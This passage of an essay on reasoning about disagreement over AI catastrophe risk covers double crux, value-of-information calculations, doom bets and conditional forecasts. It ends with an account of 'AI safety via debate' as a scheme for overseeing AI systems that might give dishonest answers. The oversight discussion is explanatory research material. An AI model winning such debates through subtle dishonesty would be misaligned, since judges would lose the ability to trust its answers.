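No controlled experiment appears to have compared double crux with ordinary argument. The most detailed evidence, from the 2023 project, is discouraging because a long search found only one weak shared crux. Hanson and Yudkowsky found a candidate crux after a month but had no agreed way to check it. The project on minority faces went better because the researchers could run an experiment on the disputed claim.

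Even a failed search for a crux can be useful. Rosenberg and colleagues learned from one that different expectations about 2030 explained little of the disagreement. People searching for a crux should also write down beforehand how much each answer would change their view, as one scientist in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* recommends. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that the question was never a crux.

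### Passing for an opponent

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which checks whether people understand the views they reject. It is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. To take it, the skeptic would write the case for concern about AI as a concerned researcher would. Judges from the concerned side would read it alongside genuine examples, and the skeptic would pass if the judges could not pick out the imitation.

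The 2023 participants had an easier task, because they only had to list the other side's best arguments and did not have to fool anyone. A full test would also show whether a person knows which arguments their opponents find most important, and why. Fogelin would probably have failed such a test on Hitchcock's view of abortion.

Some evidence suggests that arguing for an unfamiliar position is good for people. Studies have linked competitive debating, in which participants argue for whichever side they are given, to less confirmation bias and less polarized opinions. But debaters are trying to win, and a winning argument may be one that no real supporter of the position would make.

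The test is more useful for deciding what to do next than for producing agreement, since the 2023 participants understood each other fairly well and still disagreed. If the skeptic fails, the concerned researcher can explain what the imitation got wrong. If both pass, repeating the same arguments is unlikely to help, and they would do better to look for evidence neither has seen.

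## When does another round of argument stop being worth its cost?

It is rational to continue an argument as long as the expected benefit of the next round outweighs its downsides, whether that round involves looking for evidence neither side has seen or going over the old evidence again. The benefit is the total of what the round contributes to each of a person's purposes, such as learning, persuading, reaching a decision or informing an audience. The downsides include the time spent, anything better the person could have done with it, and the risk of making things worse.

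Anyone can satisfy this rule by making up numbers that fit, so the main task is estimating the benefit. The 2023 project measured the value of information by how much it would improve a person's forecasting score. Someone with a decision to make can measure it in money.

### A grant that depends on a 1% risk

Suppose the skeptic has to decide whether to approve a $100,000 grant for a safety measure. He thinks the measure would do $10 million worth of good if a catastrophe is coming and none if it isn't, so he should approve it if his probability is above 1%. At 0.12%, he expects only $12,000 worth of good, so he plans to reject it. To reach 1%, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of

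(1/99) ÷ (0.12/99.88) ≈ 8.4

Another round of argument is worth the difference between what he expects to achieve by deciding after it and what he expects to achieve by deciding now. If he would reject the grant whatever he heard, the two are the same, and the round is worth nothing to him as a decision-maker. He may still enjoy it or want to understand the subject better, but those are separate benefits. For the decision, only results that would change it count:

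value of a round = chance of a result that changes the decision × average gain from changing it

An argument with a ratio of exactly 8.4 is worth nothing to him, because it would raise his probability only to 1%, where the grant breaks even. An argument with a ratio of 20 would raise it to 2.35%. The $100,000 grant would then do about $235,000 of expected good, a gain of $135,000. If he sees a 1% chance of hearing such an argument in the next three hours, those hours are worth about $1,350 to him. If he values his time at $100 an hour, they cost him $300, so he should continue.

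Small changes to the example can reverse this answer:

| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Cost | Continue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1,350 | $300 | Yes |
| The chance of hearing the argument is 0.1% | $135 | $300 | No |
| The grant and the good it might do are a tenth as large | $135 | $300 | No |
| The round takes 15 hours | $1,350 | $1,500 | No |
| The argument has a likelihood ratio of 5 | $0 | $300 | No |

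Judging one round at a time can make the skeptic stop too early, as the last row shows. One argument with a ratio of 5 brings him to only 0.6%, but two independent arguments of that strength would bring him to 2.9%, enough for him to approve the grant. He should therefore consider the shortest series of rounds that could change his decision, even if no single round could.

An audience helps justify another round only if its members can follow the argument quickly. In the second row, the round costs the skeptic $165 more than it is worth. If colleagues with the same prior and similar grants to decide on sat through all three hours, each of them would lose $165 too. But if he spends another hour writing a summary that they can read in six minutes, each reader gains about $125 on average, and three readers are enough to make the round and the summary worthwhile.

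The concerned researcher would value the same three hours far more than the skeptic would. Suppose they agree that the strong argument has about a 20% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. The skeptic then puts the overall chance that it turns up at 1%, as in the example, and she puts it at 4.7% because she thinks a catastrophe is more likely. The argument would raise her probability of a catastrophe to 83%, and she would then value the skeptic's approval at more than $8 million. Her expected benefit from the round is about $390,000, nearly 300 times his.

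Neither of them has made a mistake, yet she will want to continue long after he wants to stop. Since either of them can end the exchange, it will end when he has had enough, unless she makes it worth his while by paying for his time or finding a way to present her case that takes him less time or effort.

### How likely can people think they are to change their minds?

The skeptic can't choose just any figure for his chance of hearing a persuasive argument. A rational person's probability is a martingale, so his 0.12% must equal the average of all the probabilities he might hold later. None of those can be below zero, which gives a limit:

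chance of ever reaching a higher probability ≤ current probability ÷ higher probability

His own estimate of his chance of ever reaching 1% can therefore be at most 12%, and of ever reaching the researcher's 20%, at most 0.6%. These limits apply even if he would later change his mind again. If he planned to stop listening the moment he reached 20%, the average of his possible final estimates, weighted by their likelihood, would still have to be 0.12%.

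Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

The same limit leaves the researcher much more room to lower her estimate. She gives an 80% chance that there will be no catastrophe, so she can think it up to about 80% likely (80 / 99.88 = 0.801) that she will one day share the skeptic's estimate of 0.12%. She may quite reasonably expect to end up as calm as he is, while he is nearly certain that he will never be as worried as she is. His confidence follows from his prior, so it is not evidence of a closed mind.

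The limit applies to a person's expectations about their own beliefs. The researcher can assign a probability of up to 20.4% to the skeptic reaching 20%, about 34 times the highest probability he can assign to it himself. Her hope is reasonable, but she can't expect him to share it when he decides whether to spend another evening arguing.

The limit also helps check whether people mean the numbers they give. If the skeptic suspects there is a one in three chance that a month of argument would raise his probability to 1%, that probability is already at least 0.33%. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss AI risk whether they are really as confident of never becoming worried as their numbers imply. One skeptic in the 2023 project asked himself much the same question and multiplied his forecast by ten.

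A person can still coherently think that their estimate will probably rise slightly. Suppose the skeptic thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build human-level AI this century, and that a catastrophe is possible only if they do. Once it is built, his estimate of the risk will rise from 0.12% to 0.133%, and he can be 90% sure today that this will happen. The 10% chance that nobody builds it, and his estimate falls to zero, balances the likely rise. Carlsmith thinks some sensible views about AI risk follow this pattern, so becoming slightly more worried each year need not be a sign of bias.

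### Costs other than time

The grant example assumes that the skeptic will change his decision if he changes his mind. *Why argue?* separates the chance of winning an argument from the chance that winning achieves what the person wanted. A salesman may doubt that he can convince a careful customer who will certainly buy once convinced, but he can easily convince a gullible, hesitant customer who rarely buys anything. If the researcher thinks the skeptic would act on a new opinion only half the time, perhaps because his committee would object, her expected benefit falls by half.

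Paglieri and Castelfranchi also distinguish the costs of arguing, which a person incurs even if everything goes well, from its dangers, the ways arguing can leave people worse off than when they started. They criticize other theorists for "argumentative optimism", the assumption that a failed argument changes nothing.

One danger of arguing further is that if a capable person tries hard to prove something and can't, listeners may conclude that it is false. This is partly rational. If the skeptic thought he had a 1% chance of hearing a strong argument, and three hours pass without one, his credence in the conclusion should fall from 0.12% to just under 0.10%. But he would be wrong to assume that nobody else could argue the case better.

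Arguing further can also widen the disagreement. A difference of opinion that seemed harmless at the start can look like stubbornness after a long discussion, and going into detail reveals new disagreements. People who begin by arguing over two presidential candidates may find that they are further apart on abortion. Arguments among friends and family carry an extra risk, because people expect support from those close to them and feel let down when they don't get it.

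*Why argue?* concludes that the golden rule is "Keep it short!" This is good advice for persuasion, but part of the reasoning is questionable. Paglieri and Castelfranchi say that once the total cost of an argument exceeds its benefit, prolonging it only makes the loss worse. But the hours already spent are gone either way, so if the skeptic and the researcher have wasted 40 hours and just found a promising new question, a 41st may be well worth spending. The better reason to keep arguments short is that people tend to make their best points first, so each further hour is less likely to produce anything new.

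People may also stop arguing too early because they tend to give too much weight to the present. Arguing takes effort now, while its benefits usually come later, if at all. Someone can sincerely plan to have a difficult conversation next week, but when the day comes, it no longer seems worth the trouble.

### Can knowing you are right justify refusing to listen?

Some philosophers argue that if you already know the answer, you can ignore arguments against it without estimating anything.

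The idea comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in a lecture in 1972. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his argument in detail, and its main steps are:

1. You know that some claim is true.
2. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, in the sense that it points to a false conclusion.
3. So you know that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
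4. If your main concern is to avoid losing a true belief, you should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence you.

Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion seems to permit anyone who knows anything to stop listening. The best-known reply, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can take knowledge away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates this with someone who knows that their car is in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, then says he saw a car just like it being towed. The person now no longer knows where the car is, and so no longer knows that Doug's report is misleading.

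Kripke answered that Harman's reply comes too late, because the dogmatist resolves to avoid the evidence while he still knows the claim, and so never encounters it. Harman's reply also doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge.

In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) gives a better reply by rejecting the third step. Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She realizes that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was canceled, she would have no good grounds for dismissing the report. So she can know that there will be an exam without knowing that all possible evidence against it is misleading. Since she never knew that all such evidence is misleading, she has no basis for resolving to ignore her friend.

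The skeptic is 99.88% sure that there will be no catastrophe. After hearing an argument with a likelihood ratio of 20, he should still think there is a 97.65% chance that its conclusion is false. He would be right to say that the argument is almost certainly misleading, but he should still approve the grant, because a 2.35% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify the money.

*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the dogmatist's conclusion that a person who knows something should ignore the evidence against it, but in a sense that offers little practical help. It is the sense in which a gravely ill woman should drink from the cup in front of her because it would cure her, although she has no idea that it would. But people can't always tell whether they know something or only think they do. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* argues that they should therefore stay open to contrary evidence, since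 it may not be misleading.

A more defensible reason to stop listening is the cost of gathering more evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that gathering evidence maximizes expected value as long as its cost is negligible. When the cost is significant, Good's argument no longer applies, and people may be right to leave some evidence unexamined. An ideal reasoner therefore needs some cost to justify not listening. Confidence reduces the expected benefit of listening, so the cost will outweigh the benefit sooner for a confident person, but confidence alone doesn't justify refusing evidence that costs nothing.

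### Fantl's defense of the closed mind

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), a summary of his 2018 book, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatist's conclusion for some everyday disputes. He calls people open-minded toward an argument if they are willing to become less confident after spending time with it, finding every step compelling, and failing to find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense, even about controversial subjects such as vaccines or who shot President Kennedy.

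His argument has three parts. First, people can know that a controversial claim is true even when they can't answer an argument against it. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are hard to refute, but people who can't find the flaw in them shouldn't start to doubt that things move. Second, people should do whatever their knowledge gives them a decisive reason to do. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be persuaded by it.

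How much less confident someone should become after failing to refute an argument depends on how often they would fail to refute a bad one. If a skilled speaker could convince an amateur of a false claim nine times out of ten, and of a true one ten times out of ten, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favor of the claim. Fantl similarly thinks that an argument that looks flawless should sometimes move amateurs less than experts, because it would look flawless to amateurs even if it weren't. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur really makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. An amateur's confidence in the original belief may be just as unreliable as their opinion of the argument.

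The rest of Fantl's case doesn't help the skeptic or the researcher. He admits that he says very little in his book about when people know they are right, and he compares his principle to the rule that it is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but anyone who is wrong about the ingredients will misapply it. The skeptic and the researcher both assign probabilities well below what knowledge would require. If both claimed to know the answer anyway, each would apply Fantl's principle and ignore the other, and the principle wouldn't show which of them was mistaken.

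Someone with a closed mind might still argue in order to persuade. Fantl thinks this is hard to do honestly with a stranger. People who announce that nothing will change their minds tend to put the other person off, and hiding it is deceptive because the other person might not have agreed to talk if they had known.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a friend who loses their job, spends months alone on social media and starts repeating the QAnon conspiracy theory. She wouldn't be open to the theory, but she could try to understand what drew the friend to it, and she could keep some of her opinions to herself without deceiving the friend. She suggests considering the person's motives, how harmful the belief is, how likely it is to spread, and how close the relationship is, all of which fit the rule about costs and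 benefits. For McCormick, the conversation could be very valuable as a way of helping her friend, even though it wouldn't help her learn whether QAnon is true.

### People expect these conversations to go worse than they do

The rule uses expected costs, and people seem to overestimate one of them, the unpleasantness of talking to someone who disagrees. *Misplaced Divides* (Wald, Kardas and Epley, 2024) reports three experiments, with 1,264 American adults, on discussing politics and religion with strangers. In the first, 450 people imagined a ten-minute conversation and predicted how positive it would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their predictions averaged 6.9 for a conversation with someone who agreed with them and 3.4 for one with someone who didn't.

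In the second study, 198 people in Chicago had real conversations about subjects such as abortion and gun control. In every condition, the conversations went better than people expected, by the widest margin among those who knew they disagreed. Afterwards, people who had disagreed rated the experience about as highly as people who had agreed. Observers who timed the recordings found that those who disagreed spent nearly seven minutes on the subject, so they hadn't simply avoided it.

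The third experiment compared video conversations with an exchange of recorded statements. People expected the two formats to be about equally pleasant, but those who disagreed enjoyed the conversations much more. Their opinions also became milder, falling from 4.1 to 2.6 on a scale where 5 is the strongest view.

That drop is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. The researchers had picked the topics on which each pair disagreed most, so some movement back toward the middle was likely anyway. The drop was also similar among people who only exchanged recordings. After a conversation, people thought their partner's view was milder than it was, estimating 1.75 when the true average was 2.84, so a pleasant talk can leave both people believing they have made more progress than they have.

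The experiments also left out the hardest cases. Nearly half of the Chicago participants had named at least one topic they refused to discuss. The British Psychological Society points out that people may behave better when they know researchers are watching, and that arguing with a relative day after day differs from meeting a stranger once.

People may also underestimate the benefits. Agranov and Detkova suggest that those who expect others to respond only weakly to information may not bother to share it. Together, these errors are a reason to be more willing to have a first conversation with an opponent, but they have little bearing on whether two people who already know each other's arguments thoroughly should have a tenth.

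### Signs that a round has added nothing

After each round, people can check whether it gave them any reason to have another. Several signs suggest that it didn't:

- Neither person can name an argument or a piece of evidence that was new to them.
- Each could have written the other's replies in advance. They can test this by doing it before the next round.
- Neither has changed a forecast, a plan, or their view of what would change their mind.
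- The conversation has moved from the subject to the other person's motives.
- Someone's probability keeps going back and forth depending on whom they last spoke to.

The last sign is that the researcher's estimate keeps moving back and forth, which is easy to mistake for open-mindedness. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated how rarely this should happen to a rational person. The probability of moving from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3, and the probability of moving back is at most 7/8, so the chance of ten such round trips is less than half a percent. If the researcher goes up to 30% after every lunch with her colleagues and down to 20% after every call with the skeptic, she is probably responding to who she is with rather than to the evidence.

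An unchanged probability isn't enough reason on its own to stop arguing. In the card game, Alice told Bob something important by repeating "1/3", and real people often need time to absorb what they have heard. One round with nothing new might just be the result of a bad evening. After two or three in a row, the chance of hearing something new is probably too low to justify another round.

### What should reopen the argument?

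Someone who decides to stop arguing should reconsider when the estimates behind that decision change. The skeptic's clearest reason to start again would be evidence with a likelihood ratio of around 8 or more, since that could change his decision about the grant. If METR reported the three dangerous capabilities that the 2023 participants considered, the median skeptic would be right at the 1% threshold.

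The decision can also change. If someone finds a way to do the same good for $30,000, the skeptic should approve the grant once his probability reaches 0.3%, and an argument with a ratio of about 2.5 would raise it that far. Arguments that weren't worth hearing before might now be worth an hour. If the price fell below $12,000, he should approve the grant at his current probability, and they could skip the argument.

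A new participant could be a good reason to resume the argument, especially one with relevant experience that neither side has. So could a format that takes less time and effort, such as a short written exchange.

Dramatic news isn't always a good reason to reopen the argument. Carlsmith describes how people became much more worried about AI when they tried a new model, even though they could have predicted that models would improve. If the skeptic already expects next year's systems to be far more capable, he should take that into account today. Their release should reopen the argument only if they differ from what he expected.

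## What can people do once they stop arguing?

The skeptic and the concerned researcher can stop arguing and still make deals with each other. Some of those deals are possible only because their priors differ.

Ignoring for now the problem of collecting the money, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 is worth $20 to the researcher and 12 cents to the skeptic. If the skeptic sells it to her for $10, she expects to gain $10 and he expects to gain $9.88. Any price between 12 cents and $20 leaves both expecting a profit, although the bet only moves money from one to the other.

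Remmelt and Marcus describe a real bet of this kind in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. (Marcus is an experienced trader, not the AI critic Gary Marcus.) Remmelt saw about a 25% chance of a crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus saw a 4% chance. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one, so the bet breaks even at a 16.7% chance of a crash. By their own estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Marcus $3,800.

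The same logic applies to contingent contracts, whose terms depend on a future event. The skeptic could promise to give $100,000 to AI safety research if METR reports the three dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030. The median skeptic in the 2023 project gave that a 1% chance, so he would expect the promise to cost him $1,000. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance, so she would expect the promise to bring in $31,500. If she gave $5,000 today to a charity he cares about in return, both would be pleased with the deal.

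### Why a shared prior leaves nothing to bet on

People with the same prior may still have different private information, which might seem a good enough reason to bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed why it isn't. In their example, which we can give to Alice and Bob, Alice wins $1 from Bob if the answer to a question is A, and Bob wins $1 from her if it is B. There is also a clue, numbered 1 to 5, and they agree on these probabilities:

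| Clue | Answer is A | Answer is B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Alice learns whether the clue is 1–2, 3–4, or 5. Bob learns whether it is 1, 2–3, or 4–5. If the clue is 3, each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so both want to bet.

Each should consider when the other would accept the bet. Bob would refuse if he knew the clue was a 1, because A is then 80% likely. So if Alice has heard "1–2" and Bob accepts, the clue must be a 2, which favors him, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if she knows the clue is a 5. Bob can work this out, so if he has heard "4–5" and Alice accepts, the clue must be a 4, which favors her, and he should refuse too. The bet can go ahead only when the clue is a 3, and then each has a 50% chance of winning, so anyone who even slightly dislikes risk would turn it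 down.

The general theorem applies to people who have already made every trade that benefits them both. Private information can't give them a reason to make a further trade if it is common knowledge that both would accept it. Milgrom and Stokey report that a colleague named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member.

The theorem requires what Milgrom and Stokey call concordant beliefs, which Morris, in *Trade and Information*, describes as an "agreed interpretation of signals", but it doesn't require identical priors. The skeptic and the researcher can therefore bet once because their priors differ, but news they interpret alike gives them no reason to bet again. If public news makes them want a second bet, that suggests they also disagree about what the news means.

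### How can anyone bet on extinction?

The researcher could never collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The pessimist gets the money first and pays it back with a bonus if the world survives.

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world by January 1, 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. Yudkowsky hoped to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world, and asked him to announce that motive.

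The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems, because it is also a loan. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030, so Caplan's terms are better for him only if he puts the chance of doom by then above about 35%. If he could borrow only at 5.5% above inflation, Caplan's terms would be about as good as an ordinary loan even if he saw no risk of doom. Caplan sees the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

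Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Greg Colburn $250 and that Colburn agreed to pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to go, the bet is better for Colburn than a 2% loan only if he thinks doom by then is at least 46% likely.

Our pair would find it much harder to agree on useful terms. A 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 means an 80% chance of having to repay, so the researcher would break even by promising to repay 25% more than the loan plus ordinary interest. Over 74 years, that adds only 0.3 percentage points a year to the interest rate. Small errors in forecasting interest rates would matter more than the difference in their beliefs, and their heirs would have to settle the debt.

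This also weakens Caplan's complaint that sincere pessimists would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Someone who expects the world to end by 2030 might do that, but a 20% risk spread over most of a century hardly justifies it. Lenders also face a problem, as a comment on *Betting on bad futures* points out, because a borrower who expects the world to end next year has little reason to save for the repayment.

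### Betting on something sooner

Most people who want to bet about AI therefore choose events they expect to live to see. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who expects AI to transform the economy but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, Caplan himself finds it plausible that the world economy has changed dramatically enough in at least one year.

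Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, has a bet under way with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), they listed ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new movie to making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide.

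At these odds, Brundage should expect to make money only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. Marcus's acceptance shows only that he puts Brundage's chances below 91%. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

On September 2, 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). He is not a neutral judge, and the figure has since become harder to defend. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof is relevant to the scientific discovery task and to another task, in which AI must convert mathematicians' proofs into a form that computers can check. But the discovery task allows little or no human involvement, and VentureBeat notes that human researchers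 still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Brundage also loses if AI fails any three tasks on a list that includes writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, so he could lose even if AI transforms mathematics. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that forecast is too old to be a good guide to his chances now.

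Another bet ended early because one side changed his mind. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that AI would not be able to write number theory papers worthy of a top journal on its own by 2030. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. No AI-generated paper had yet met the terms, but he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explains that he had expected AI to need more of the skills human mathematicians use, but its superhuman knowledge made up for many of the skills it lacked.

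Litt and Besiroglu bet directly on what they disagreed about. Proxy bets in a disagreement about extinction are less informative, as the Olympiad wager showed, because the loser can often keep the same view about extinction.

### Writing down what would change your mind

People can make it harder to shrug off a result by registering conditional forecasts, which state in advance how probable they would consider one event if another happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of what an informative pair of forecasts might look like, each about a different short-term question:

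| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the short-term event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

If the weighted average of someone's two conditional forecasts doesn't match their current forecast, they have found a mistake before the event happens. Once it has happened, they can compare what they think with what they said they would think, and a large difference needs an explanation.

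Anyone can register forecasts of this kind in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It pairs that question with each of four nearer-term indicators.

A conditional forecast isn't a promise, since other news will arrive in the meantime. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that such a forecast also doesn't show what causes what. The researcher might give catastrophe a higher probability if governments pass strict AI laws, because governments would be most likely to pass them after a frightening accident. Her forecast wouldn't be an argument against the laws.

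### When do a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for the same policy?

Two people who need to act before the evidence arrives can look for a policy that both accept. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both risks were far too high.

Whether that is right depends on the policy's break-even probability, which is higher if the policy removes only part of the risk:

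break-even probability = cost of the policy ÷ (harm of the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Here are three policies with invented costs, measured as a share of the harm the catastrophe would do:

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 25%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent safety audits | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
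| A ten-year pause in AI development | 5% | 50% | 10% | No | Yes |
| A permanent ban | 30% | 90% | 33% | No | No |

The skeptic's reasoning holds for the audits and the ban but fails for the pause. It works best for precautions that require little sacrifice, which may be why the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups could agree on audits and protection for whistleblowers. Marcus and Brundage also favor some caution about rapid progress, despite their opposite forecasts.

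The reasoning also fails when the question is how much to do. If each doubling of a safety budget removes the same amount of risk, the best budget is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 25% should then want to spend 25 times as much as someone who puts it at 1%, even though both want to spend something.

### Averaging, voting and deferring

The pair will find it harder to agree on the pause, because its break-even probability of 10% lies between their estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The average of their probabilities, 10.06%, is just high enough to justify the pause, but the geometric mean of their odds is again too low.

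Another weakness of simple averaging is that the result depends on whether people average before or after they respond to new evidence. If they average first and then learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, their shared probability rises to 91.8%. If each responds to the evidence first and they then average, they get 53.4%. The midpoint of the odds gives 63.4% in either order, but it lets one extreme forecast dominate the result. If the researcher pooled her 20% this way with the one in a billion of Claire, the skeptic from the 2023 project, they would get about 0.0016%.

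A larger group could vote, but the outcome would then depend on who takes part. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute count 89 experts and 80 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If every expert had given the first figure and every superforecaster the second, a vote on whether the risk was above 1% would have passed by 89 to 80. With five more superforecasters and five fewer experts, it would have failed by 85 to 84.

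Deferring to a third party avoids both problems, if they can find one whose judgment they both trust. Superforecasters are an obvious choice, but their good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in November.

### Is one probability enough?

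All three methods can hide why people disagree. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET brief that recommends asking separately about the evidence for and against a risk, also proposes a way to express the answers. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. He then distinguishes three numbers:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. We know that one side of the six has one, so it is 1/6.
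- **Plausibility** is what remains after we remove the evidence against a star. Two sides are blank, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability** is our best estimate of the chance of rolling a star. One of the three sides we have seen has one, so Lohn suggests 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents our ignorance. For AI risk, Lohn would have experts divide 100% among certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. A skeptic might answer 0.05%, 49.95% and 50%, and a concerned researcher 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by leaving out ignorance and dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 0.1% for the skeptic and 25% for the researcher. The two would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Knowing this, they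 could stop discussing the case for catastrophe and concentrate on the case against it.

It is less clear how to turn these numbers into a decision. Lohn admits that different rules for combining experts' answers can give very different results. In his example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule.

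Leaving out the ignorance is also a choice. If we instead split it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the skeptic's probability would rise from 0.1% to about 25%, and the researcher's from 25% to about 50%. Choosing how to treat ignorance is much like choosing a prior, so the skeptic and the researcher could easily disagree about that too.

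## Does oversight by debate depend on the judge's priors?

The skeptic and the researcher could also argue before a judge instead of trying to convince each other. Some AI safety researchers want to supervise advanced AI systems in a similar way, by having them argue before a human who knows less than they do. That human would have priors too.

### How the proposal works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a problem with training AI systems on human approval. People can often judge an answer they couldn't have produced themselves, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. Another AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms might be flawed too, and so might any criticism of those. Their solution is a game:

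1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to win as often as possible.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. Systems that debate well go straight to the deciding point, so they never list everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February.

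After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without holding a debate. Whether the answer is honest depends on which strategy won during training. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, honesty is the winning strategy even for a system trained only to win. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and expect it to hold in some settings and perhaps not in others.

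### Debates that narrow to one checkable step

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They prove that a debate between perfect players can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

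For example, suppose two systems debate how many primes there are among the first 2^100 whole numbers, or about 10^30. The judge can test whether one number is prime but could never test them all. One system claims a total and says how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first system then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

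The judge may not need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one system writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a faulty step. For a calculation with a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it.

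The judge's priors hardly matter in debates like these. The skeptic and the researcher might have guessed very different totals, but they would get the same result when they tested the last number. Because that test is never wrong, its result should persuade anyone who wasn't already completely certain of a different answer.

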